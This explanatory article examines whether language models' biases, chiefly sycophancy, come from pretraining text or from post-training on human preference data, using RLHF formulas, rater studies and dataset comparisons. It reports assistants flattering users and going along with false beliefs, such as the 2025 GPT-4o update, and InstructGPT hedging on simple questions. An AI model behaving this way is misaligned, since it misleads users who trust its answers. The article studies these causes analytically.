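# Why "new" and "inherited" bias are hard to tell apart when preference data is human

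## What does it mean to ask whether a model's bias is new?

Developers build a large language model, a program that predicts text, in two phases. They first train it on a vast body of writing, most of it from the web, to produce a base model. They then train the base model on material prepared for the purpose until it answers questions as an assistant should. This second phase is called post-training, and it includes safety training. Finished assistants tend to favor some opinions, groups or styles of answer, and researchers call many of these tendencies biases. Researchers often ask whether a model inherited a given bias from human writing or acquired it in post-training.

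A user asks an assistant how to wake up the 90 per cent of the brain that people never use, and the assistant replies with a programme of exercises. When someone asks it neutrally whether people use only a tenth of their brains, the same assistant answers that this is a myth. It can give the correct answer, but it went along with the first user's belief. This is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief when that belief is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it in much the same way and excludes errors that a model would make whatever the user believed.

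The two usual explanations for a model's tendency to please people are hard to separate when post-training uses human preference data. One is that the model picked up the habit from human text, in which people humour each other all the time, which would make the bias inherited. The other is that safety training and the rest of post-training taught it to please, which would make the bias new.

### What each stage of training takes from people

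In pretraining, a base model learns to continue text that people wrote for one another, with no model in mind. This alone does not make it an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more questions about capitals.

The later stages took their standard form with InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes them in detail. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce the data, and the demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. Here too the model learns from people's words, but these people were paid to write on request and followed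 instructions.

Preference labels came next. For each of some 33,000 prompts, the model produced several answers and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them. The contractors worked from the developer's written guidelines on how to judge an answer, and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. A label records only which of the model's answers the rater preferred, out of those shown. Any two raters agreed about 73% of the time.

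The developer then uses the labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. Training adjusts the scores until they reproduce the raters' choices as well as they can under a fixed rule:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to pick either one. If answer A scores two points higher, they should pick it about 88% of the time. From here on, the reward model is used in place of the raters, including on answers that no rater saw.

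Last comes optimization, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used reinforcement learning for this: the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the model toward whatever scored well. People contributed about 31,000 prompts to this stage and no judgments. A penalty holds the policy (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers) near its starting point, which for InstructGPT was the model that had already learned from demonstrations. Shapira and colleagues give the ideal outcome of this trade between score and penalty:

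new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(β × score) ÷ a constant that makes the total 1

The number β is the optimization pressure. At β = 1, an answer that scores one point above a rival gains on it by a factor of about 2.7, and at β = 2 by a factor of about 7.4. (Ouyang and colleagues and Lambert use the same letter for the strength of the penalty, so their β runs the other way.)

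Other methods apply the same labels differently. Direct preference optimization trains the model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. Best-of-N draws N answers from the unchanged model, scores them and keeps the top one, so increasing N has a similar effect to increasing β.

Post-training recipes have grown since 2022, and people now write a smaller share of the text used in them. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert helped develop, starts with about a million demonstrations, most of them from other models, and ends with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

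### Biased against which standard?

According to *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, Ronald Fisher used "bias" to mean the gap between the estimated and true values of a quantity. The word took on its negative sense later. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) discusses a broader definition by Danks and London, which counts any deviation from a standard as a bias, and objects that every crime would then be a bias. Its own definition covers only deviations from standards of symmetry. It advises anyone who calls a system biased to name the standard and say whether the deviation is undesirable, and why. This advice applies under either definition. The standard is the baseline, and it may come from a population, a text or another model. People who argue about language models use at least these three kinds of baseline and do not always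 say which one they mean.

One standard for judging bias is truth, or a norm of good reasoning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measure more than 30 "cognitive biases" against this standard. To test for anchoring, they ask a model what level of some resource it would allocate, then ask again after first mentioning an arbitrary figure of 74%, and score the difference between the answers on a scale from −1 to 1. The norm is that the figure should make no difference. People are also prone to anchoring, but that doesn't affect the model's score.

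Another baseline is what some group of people does or thinks. A model is biased in this sense if its answers misrepresent the group, as a bad sample misrepresents a population. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024), drawing on Danks and London, points out that this kind of bias can differ from moral and legal bias, since data that represents a society faithfully also reflects its history and so can still lead to unjust decisions.

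The third is the developer's intention. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), one reason for publishing it is to let people tell a bug from a feature. The Spec's defaults include avoiding sycophancy and being truthful, and only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness.

Suppose that 30 in 100 people would leave the myth uncorrected if a friend asked them the brain question. An assistant that leaves it uncorrected 30 times in 100 matches what people do, but departs from the truth and from OpenAI's stated intention. One that corrects every user departs a long way from what people do, while keeping to the truth and to that intention. If a user openly asks for an article in the voice of someone who believes the myth, an assistant that writes it departs from the truth but does what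 its developer intended.

Whether a bias counts as new also depends on the baseline. A base model that continues a credulous question with a credulous answer is not yet an assistant, so it does not violate anyone's specification for one. If the assistant trained from it behaves the same way, the bias is new relative to what the developer intended, even though the behaviour has not changed.

### Why "human or new?" has no single answer

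Suppose raters see two candidate answers to the brain question, a friendly one with exercises and a correct one that rejects the question's premise, and they choose the friendly one more often than not. The reward model learns to score agreement higher, and optimization then makes agreement more common than it was in the base model. The tendency is human because it reflects the raters' own taste. Post-training also introduced it, or at least this much of it, because without those labels the assistant would agree less. Asking whether the bias is human or new therefore confuses two separate questions, who a tendency comes from and when in training it arrived.

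In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and the update's other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, not a controlled test. If it is right, the push towards sycophancy came from real people's preferences, and the change in the model came from a particular post-training run. The sycophancy also went against OpenAI's Model Spec, even though the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed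 to like it.

Sometimes a model can show a behaviour that neither the text nor the raters taught it. InstructGPT, too, sometimes accepted a false premise in a user's instruction. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that few prompts in the training data contained false premises, so the model had few examples from which to learn to correct them. If a habit of going along with the user survives for this reason, it is old in the sense that post-training did not create it, but it persists because of a gap in post-training.

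The training stages are not fully separate either, because a reward model is usually itself a pretrained language model with a new output. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments in which reward models trained on identical preference data still favoured different values depending on their base model. Values that seem to come from the raters therefore come partly from the pretraining text.

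Published studies disagree about where a model's biases come from. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven base models and their finished versions which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China, while the finished version favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1. Bladon and Bent conclude that post-training creates such biases. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases are shaped mainly by pretraining, because models with the same base have more similar biases than models with the same later training data.

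These findings are compatible. They concern different behaviours, and the two teams mean different things by "origin". Bladon and Bent looked for the stage at which a preference becomes visible, while Itzhak and colleagues looked for the ingredient that best accounts for a pattern across many biases. Bladon and Bent concede that a base model may hold a latent preference that their test does not bring out, and Itzhak and colleagues build their account on roughly that possibility. The title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* also shows how hard it is to separate "humans" from "data", because the pretraining data is human writing and whatever the humans in post-training wanted presumably reached the model as data.

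A single model can show evidence of both new and inherited bias. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave 4,442 requests such as "choose a random popular butterfly" to successive versions of the open model Olmo 3 and counted how often one answer dominated. One answer dominated on 17.8% of requests for the base model, 35.8% after training on demonstrations, 46.2% after direct preference optimization and 51.5% after a final round of reinforcement learning. Most of that increase looks like new bias. But dominant answers that persisted when the request was reworded rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%, so most of this more robust bias was already in the base model.

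A better question is which part of training would have to change to change a specific behaviour, measured against a stated baseline. The tendency may be inherited, amplified, selected from among competing tendencies, or generated by the optimization itself, and more than one of these can apply to the same behaviour.

### What the answer decides

The distinction matters to developers because new and inherited biases need different fixes, and a fix meant for one can have no effect on the other.

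If the assistant agrees with false beliefs because of the text it first learned from, the direct remedy is to filter that text and repeat pretraining, which takes far more computation than repeating the later stages. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining the largest InstructGPT model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for training on demonstrations and 60 for reinforcement learning. Post-training's share has grown since then, but Lambert puts it at about 5% of total computation for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model.

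The easier option is to train over the inherited tendency, but there is some evidence that this works less well for tendencies with roots in pretraining. When Vo and colleagues trained the model further for variety, biases that survive rewording fell by 4.5 percentage points and the others by 10.3. That gap may overstate the difference, because the biases that survive rewording were rarer to begin with (10.8% of requests against 25.0%). If those were the starting points, both kinds fell by about two fifths. Changing only the prompt did produce a proportional gap, cutting the biases that survive rewording by roughly 15% and the others by roughly 23%.

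Filtering would do little about raters who reward agreement. To address that, the developer has to choose different raters or change their guidelines. Guidelines do seem to affect the model, sometimes too strongly. OpenAI told its raters to reward epistemic humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions with clear answers.

The bias may also come from the reward model rather than the raters. If raters would prefer a response that corrects the user but the reward model scores agreement higher, the reward model needs fixing, not the rater guidelines. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of reward models with those of people on a set of superficial features. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's. The paper traces the fault to artifacts in the training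 data and proposes adding training pairs that penalize the feature, so fixing the model and fixing the labels are not always separate tasks. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five high-quality reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They could correct some biases inside the finished reward model with few new labels, but others were hard to correct this way.

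Finally, the scores may favor agreement only slightly while training optimizes strongly for them. In that case, the developer can lower β, or N in best-of-N. But because β multiplies every difference in score, lowering it also sacrifices some of the accuracy and helpfulness that the training was for. Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower fix, the smallest change to the reward that stops agreement with false beliefs from rising above its starting level. This change is a penalty on agreement, and to apply it the developer must be able to recognize when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong.

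## How human is human preference data?

A developer choosing among those remedies has to know whose preference a label records. When a rater marks the friendly answer to the brain question as better than the correction, the choice is the rater's. But a model probably wrote both answers, and the developer hired the rater, wrote the guidelines and chose the questions on the form.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

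P(prompt) × P(two answers, given the prompt) × P(label, given the prompt and the answers)

Usually people write the prompts, models write the answers, and people supply the labels. Changing any of the three changes the data, even if the raters' tastes stay the same. The developer influences all three by deciding where the prompts come from, which models answer them, and who judges the answers under what instructions.

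### Who the rater is

To choose raters for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI gave applicants a screening test and kept those who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful answers. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that one of the four selection criteria was agreement with OpenAI's own researchers. A developer that hires raters partly because they agree with its staff puts some of its own judgment into the labels before rating begins. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the result as a model aligned to the stated preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

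The screening may not have changed much. OpenAI also hired raters who had not taken the test and whose labels it did not use for training. These raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group, and they also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from. Ouyang and colleagues also split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by raters in the held-out group and 72.4% of those made by raters in the training groups. So the labels reflect a good deal that these raters have in common. All of them came through the same two vendors, though, so the result does not show how well they represent the people who use the model.

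If every pair of answers divided the raters in the same proportion, 73% agreement would mean that about 84 in 100 raters picked one answer and 16 picked the other. Some of this disagreement probably comes from oversight rather than taste. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), whose methods InstructGPT followed, the researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Fixed differences in taste would not disappear so easily. One researcher may have pointed out an error the other had missed, or they may have settled on a convention, in which case their labels would reflect the team's convention more than either person's own preference.

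It also matters whether the rater is the user. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to prompts that OpenAI's customers had written, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that a rater may misjudge what a customer wanted. In two newer datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, people rated answers in their own conversations, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026). The difference is large for sycophancy. A contractor who reads a stranger's question about the brain may reward the friendly answer, but that answer doesn't flatter the contractor. A rater who typed the question holds the false belief, so the better answer tells them they are wrong. The label looks the same in the data whether it is a guess about what a stranger would like or a reaction to being agreed with.

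### The conditions of the work

A rater can prefer the correction only if they know that the 90 per cent claim is a myth or stop to look it up. Someone who is tired or has a quota to meet may do neither. The label would then come partly from the rater and partly from whoever set the quota.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to audit labels for effects of this kind. They use "rater state" to mean a person's attention, emotions and self-control while rating, as opposed to stable traits such as age or politics. They hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation and delay any advice. The paper contains a mathematical model, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data from preference raters. The evidence of strain it cites comes mainly from content moderators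 and safety labellers, who view disturbing material in high volumes with little support. It is still unknown whether people who compare chatbot answers work under similar conditions, and whether this changes their labels.

The model shows why a small effect could matter. Suppose a fraction f of the labels come from raters in the strained state, and this state raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ. Across all the labels, the probability then rises by f × δ. With the paper's illustrative values of 20% for f and 15 percentage points for δ, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47. A reward model that fits this split exactly scores the comforting answer 0.12 higher than it otherwise would. Optimization then multiplies that answer's odds against its rival by e^(β × 0.12), which is about 1.13 at β = 1 and 3.3 at β = 10.

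Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not help, because the new labels contain the same shift. If the raters also share an employer, a schedule and a stream of material, their judgments may be correlated, which would make the shift harder to measure but not larger. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the real correlation directly.

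Outsiders can test only part of this. A public preference dataset typically contains the prompts, answers, labels and often timestamps, but no record of workload, breaks or what the rater had seen earlier that day. The prediction closest to the proposed cause is that raters like validating answers more as their exposure to distressing content increases, and testing it requires the developer's internal records. Even if correct, the hypothesis would explain little about the brain question, since it predicts a strong effect on prompts about distress or loneliness and almost none on neutral requests for information. Raters who skip fact-checking because they are in a hurry would need a separate study.

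### Taste or company policy

Some labels come close to recording what a rater likes. For HH-RLHF, an early public dataset, the AI company Anthropic largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's hope that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gave raters more guidance, with written instructions and about 100 of the researchers' own example comparisons. The better a rater follows such examples, the more the label records the researchers' judgment.

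Ouyang and colleagues had InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness to the user first when labelling answers for training. For the final evaluations, the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since this was what the researchers really cared about. A conscientious rater could therefore prefer the exercises in a training label and the correction in an evaluation without changing their mind about either answer. Anyone who saw only the training label might take it as evidence that people like to have their beliefs confirmed.

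Policy can also have the opposite effect. A rater required to follow the default against sycophancy in OpenAI's Model Spec would choose the answer that corrects the user, even if they enjoyed the friendly one more. If an assistant trained on such labels corrected its users more often than people correct their friends, the raters' taste would not be the reason.

No set of guidelines decides every case. Buyl and colleagues call the judgment left to the rater "discretion", a term from law, where judges also have to weigh conflicting principles. In their example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Raters will pick different answers depending on whether they care most about accuracy, getting the user to see a doctor or calming the user down, and each can justify the choice with a sound principle.

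To measure how often raters need this discretion, they took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that gathered principles from users. They applied these to pairs of answers that people had already labelled, in HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. For each pair, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer fitted each principle better, if either did. If at least one principle favours an answer and none opposes it, there is a consensus and the rater has nothing to decide. If principles conflict, or none applies, the rater has to choose. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs.

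Even when the principles agreed on which answer was better, the raters chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because the raters had never been given these principles and the consensus was GPT-4o's reading of them. When GPT-4o was asked which answer it preferred, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, as one would expect, since the consensus came from its own judgments. The 28.9% is better read as how often the HH-RLHF raters disagreed with one model's interpretation of one list of principles.

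The same experiment also compared the PKU-SafeRLHF raters' separate labels for helpfulness and safety with the consensus. The raters went against it in 20.0% of the helpfulness labels and 14.0% of the safety labels, so the wording of the question affects the answer. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF went against the consensus in 21–23% of cases, less often than the raters whose labels they had learned from. This suggests that some of the raters' departures were inconsistent and cancelled out in training, while the rest were regular enough for a model to learn.

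A developer can also leave out human raters. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares answers using a list of written principles, applying one principle at a time. People wrote the principles but did not judge the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that UltraFeedback, a common source of training data, also consists of AI-generated feedback. Researchers classify both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF as preference data, so that label does not show whether a person made the choices.

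### Raters can reward only what they are shown

If every candidate answer to the brain question accepts the myth, the rater has to choose one that does. The reward model may then learn which kind of agreement people like best, but not whether they would have preferred a correction. For InstructGPT, most of the candidates came from OpenAI's own models after they had been trained on demonstrations, so the raters were mostly choosing among answers that reflected habits OpenAI's earlier training had already encouraged.

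Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how narrow this choice can be. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and prepared answers that reflected different values. One contrast was between traditional or religious values and secular ones. Another was between "survival" values, which prioritize economic and physical security, and "self-expression" values, which prioritize individual autonomy. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each saw 20 prompts and chose among four answers: one from each end of a contrast, a balanced one and an ordinary answer from a Llama model. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to sort those answers by the same values.

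In every country, people's choices spread widely around the balanced middle. When answering in English, all 21 models stayed almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive corner, which held only 41% of the individual human scores. Some of the human spread must be chance, because each person's score on a contrast averages only a few choices. People also chose from a range of answers, while the models had to write one without being shown any options.

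Raters usually see at most four answers to a prompt, and they can't express values that none of those answers reflect. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from a model in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Raising the randomness of the sampling did not reliably help, because it varies the words more than the values.

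Asking a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values" did raise coverage, to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival-oriented ones, so the models could write such answers but did not do so by default. The researchers also tried to steer models towards each kind of value with four common methods. All four performed poorly with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, and substantially better with the deliberately varied answers from one model.

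Raters may hold a preference that their labels don't show. If an assistant trained on such data sounds secular whoever it talks to, the raters may have had little to do with it. The same applies to sycophancy. A developer who wants to know whether raters prefer to be corrected has to include corrections among the answers, some of them as friendly and well written as the answers that agree. Otherwise, raters who reject a correction because it is curt will seem to object to being corrected.

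Some preference datasets use answers written by people rather than models. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes Stanford Human Preferences as 385,000 comparisons between comments that people wrote on Reddit, each labeled with the comment that other users collectively preferred. People also wrote the questions, so in that sense the dataset is about as human as preference data gets, but they were Reddit users addressing one another, and none of them was judging an assistant.

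### What the form leaves out

InstructGPT's raters ranked answers, scored each one's overall quality from 1 to 7, and ticked boxes if, for example, it failed to follow the instruction, made something up, gave harmful advice or expressed an opinion. No box was for agreeing with a user's mistake. At first the form also asked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped this because raters had to speculate too much about how someone might use the answer. The reward model learned only from the rankings. A ranking of four answers gives it 6 pairs to learn from, and a ranking of nine gives it 36.

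Newer forms differ in how much they record about a rater's preferences. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, PRISM's raters score every answer from 1 to 100, while Community Alignment's raters mark only their favourite of four. Suppose the four answers to the brain question are the friendly one with exercises, a kind correction, a curt correction and a refusal, and the rater likes the friendly one best. On PRISM's form, the kind correction might score 88 against the friendly answer's 90, which would show that the rater barely minded being corrected. Community Alignment's form would record only that the other three answers lost to the friendly one, so nobody could tell which of the three the rater liked most. PRISM's form would give up to six usable pairs here, and Community Alignment's would give three.

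Raters' reasons are harder to preserve than their scores. The rater may have picked the friendly answer for its tone, for its exercises, or because they believed the myth. Each reason would call for different behaviour on the next prompt, and the reward model has to infer the reason from many labels. Zhang and colleagues asked raters to explain their choices, and 44% of the labels in Community Alignment include a good-quality written explanation. However, the standard rule for fitting a reward model uses only the choices, so a developer has to take an extra step to use the explanations.

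### Why preference datasets disagree

Because so many people shape preference data, two human datasets can push a model in opposite directions. Movva and colleagues looked for such conflicts in seven widely used datasets. They first removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their results concern taste more than correctness. Then they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each pair of answers by a few recurring differences, and had a language model name the feature behind each difference, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses user's request". Finally, they estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

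The method separates the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences its raters express. If the two answers in each pair never differ in some respect, the labels can't show what people think about it. On average, the features gave 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so they capture much, but far from all, of what the labels contain. The estimates are correlations, so raters may seem to favor or reject a feature because of something that tends to accompany it.

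Clear answers with headings and lists did well in almost every dataset. Many other preferences reversed from one dataset to another, as the four examples in the table show. LMArena is a public website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, and "Reddit" refers to the Stanford Human Preferences dataset.

| Feature of the answer | Raters tend to favour it | Raters tend to disfavour it |
|---|---|---|
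| Refuses or deflects an unethical request | HH-RLHF | LMArena |
| Makes a flippant joke | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| Uses an informal tone | LMArena | PRISM |
| Takes a critical stance and stresses the drawbacks | Reddit | Community Alignment |

The last row is relevant to sycophancy. In Community Alignment, an answer that framed things optimistically and left out criticism was 12 percentage points more likely to win, while Reddit users rewarded criticism. Whether human preferences favour pleasing answers therefore depends on the dataset. A developer who pools several datasets combines their conflicting preferences, which can affect a model in ways that no single group of raters intended.

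Differences between the raters explain only part of this. PRISM and Community Alignment both told people to start a conversation about values, but they measured different things. In PRISM, the answers to a question about abortion or religion differed mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question, while in Community Alignment they differed in content, such as whether they gave practical steps or advice about mindset. Movva and colleagues think the likely cause is how the answers were produced, since PRISM drew them independently from 21 models and Community Alignment asked one model for varied answers. The raters also differed between the two datasets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of how the answers were produced.

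A label can also give the wrong impression of what a rater prefers. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment probably doesn't explain the result. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. A reward model could learn to penalize sustainability from these labels, even though the raters seem to have been penalizing irrelevance.

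One experiment showed that human votes had taught a reward model to prefer unsafe answers. The votes came from LMArena users, who had no company policy to apply but disliked refusals. An answer that refused was 31 percentage points less likely to win, often against an answer with toxic content. The model trained on these votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would give 25%. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly and retrained the model. It then picked the safe answer in 46.2% of the tests, with no measurable loss in its other abilities.

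### Model-written text on the "human" side

The idea that a base model reflects human writing and post-training adds the rest fits GPT-3, from 2020, better than it fits recent models. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have posted their chatbot conversations online and published text that chatbots helped them write. A base model trained on web text collected after that learns from this material too, including how assistants talk.

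This can hide where a habit began. Suppose that preference training made an early assistant more sycophantic, and that many of its conversations were then posted online. A base model trained on those pages has seen how assistants respond to users with false beliefs. If a researcher formats the brain question as a chat, this base model may reply with a friendly programme of exercises, because an assistant in its training text would have done so. Preference training might then add little, since the habit is already about as strong as the reward would make it. Comparing the base model with its finished version would suggest that the sycophancy was inherited. That would be correct for this model, but the habit would have come from an earlier model's preference training.

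A base model whose training text ends before late 2022 avoids most of this problem. But it is also older and usually weaker than the models people now ask about, so a difference between the two could have other causes.

Raters can also bring model-written text into the data. A contractor who is unsure about the brain claim might ask a chatbot, and one who has to write a demonstration might let a chatbot draft it. This could improve the data if the chatbot correctly identifies the claim as a myth. It could also add the chatbot's preferences to the data as if they were the contractor's, and a file that lists only prompts, answers and labels would not show this. Open recipes such as Tülu 3 at least disclose where their demonstrations came from. When a developer doesn't disclose this, readers can only assume that the contractors wrote the text themselves.

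## What separates inherited, amplified, selected and optimization-generated tendencies?

If a finished assistant goes along with the brain myth more often than its base model did, we can ask how much the tendency grew and what made it grow. The labels "inherited" and "new" don't separate these questions. In this section, "inherited" and "amplified" describe how a tendency's strength compares before and after post-training, while "selected" and "optimization-generated" describe what caused a change.

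| Term | Question it answers | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | How strong was it before and after? | The base model already had the tendency at about the strength seen after post-training |
| Amplified | How strong was it before and after? | The base model had it at a measurable rate, and it is stronger after post-training |
| Selected | What made it grow? | The preference signal favoured it over rival behaviours that the base model could also produce |
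| Optimization-generated | What made it grow? | Its direction or strength comes from the reward model's errors, the pooling of labels or the training algorithm, and raters would not show or endorse it if asked directly |

Suppose the base model accepts the myth in 20 of 100 answers to the brain question. If the finished assistant does so in 21, the tendency is inherited. If it does so in 40, the tendency is amplified, but we can't tell why from these counts alone. Perhaps the raters preferred the friendly answer and the reward model learned this from them, which would make the tendency both amplified and selected. Or the raters may have preferred the correction, and the reward model scored the friendly answer higher by mistake. The tendency would then be amplified and optimization-generated, even though the rise from 20 to 40 would be the same.

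A tendency can also have both causes. If raters mildly prefer the friendly answer and hard training makes the model agree 99 times in 100, the tendency's direction came from the raters, but much of its strength came from the algorithm.

A tendency can be called "inherited" even if post-training changed it along the way. Demonstrations might cut agreement from 20% to 5%, and reward training might then bring it back to 20%. Comparing the base model with the finished one would show no change, yet removing the preference labels would produce a much less sycophantic assistant. If agreement grows because the demonstrations contain a lot of it, neither causal term fits, since no preference signal was involved. To catch such cases, a researcher has to measure the model between stages as well as before and after post-training.

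### How reward training reweights answers

Reward training maximizes the policy's average score minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. Training divides this divergence by β, so a larger β means a smaller penalty for the same change.

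*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the KL penalty is needed because, without it, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer, even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly.

With the penalty, the best policy strikes a balance. If shifting a little probability from one answer to another could still improve the total, the policy would not yet be the best one. At the optimum, therefore, the score minus (1/β) × log(new probability ÷ base probability) has to be the same for every answer. Rearranging this gives the reweighting formula from earlier, with the sign ∝ ("proportional to") in place of the scaling constant:

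new probability ∝ base probability × e^(β × score)

Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, an answer with a good score still loses ground if its rivals score better.

If training starts from a model that has already learned from demonstrations, the "base probability" is that model's. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show that the demonstration stage also multiplies the base model's probability of each answer. The multiplier is the answer's frequency in the demonstrations divided by its probability in the base model.

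Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a belief in light of evidence. The base model is the prior, or starting belief, about what text to produce. The exponentiated score is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior, the revised belief. For example, if the score is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the ideal trained model writes what the base model would write, given that the text is inoffensive. (Both Korbak and colleagues and Li and Liu use β for the inverse of the optimization pressure.)

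For the brain question, the "evidence" is about what raters prefer, not how much of the brain people use. A model can therefore carry out this update perfectly and end up agreeing with the myth more often.

The Bayesian reading also separates two ways training can go wrong. The scores may define the wrong target, as when a reward model mispredicts what raters want, or the algorithm may fail to reach the target the scores define. Either failure can produce an optimization-generated tendency.

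The formula cannot show which cause was at work, because it fits almost any pair of models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* notes that, under mild conditions, any model can be treated as a reward-trained version of any other, with a score that depends on the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The paper calculates the score that would turn Google's Gemma 2 into Meta's Llama 3.2 when the question is what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. When the score was weighted towards words the models actually use, "Freedom" ranked highest and "Love" second lowest. But Meta did not make Llama by training Gemma to favour "Freedom". A score recovered from two models describes how they differ, and finding the cause of the difference requires other evidence.

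### Two answers to the brain question

Suppose that the model has only two possible answers, the friendly one and the correction. Writing the formula once for each and dividing one by the other removes the scaling constant, which is the same in both:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

The odds are the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of correcting, and the gap is the friendly answer's score minus the correction's score. With one friendly answer and one correction, the multiplier on the odds is e^(β × gap). With many of each, Shapira and colleagues show that the multiplier is the average of e^(β × score) over the friendly answers divided by the same average over the corrections.

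A gap of 1 corresponds to raters choosing the friendly answer about 73% of the time. A base model that agrees 20% of the time has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. With this gap, the odds grow by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1, to 0.68, a probability of 40%. At β = 3 they grow by a factor of 20, to about 5, a probability of 83%. The table also includes a base model that agrees once in a thousand answers.

| Base rate of agreeing | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 | β = 8 |
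|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 13% | 75% |

As β rises, the rare behaviour stays rare for a long stretch and then quickly becomes common. At β = 4, halfway to 8, it has reached only 5%. It becomes the more common answer once β × gap exceeds the natural logarithm of the starting odds against it, which is about 6.9 for a base rate of 0.1% and 1.4 for a base rate of 20%. Li and Liu note that the change can therefore look sudden, even though the formula contains no jump.

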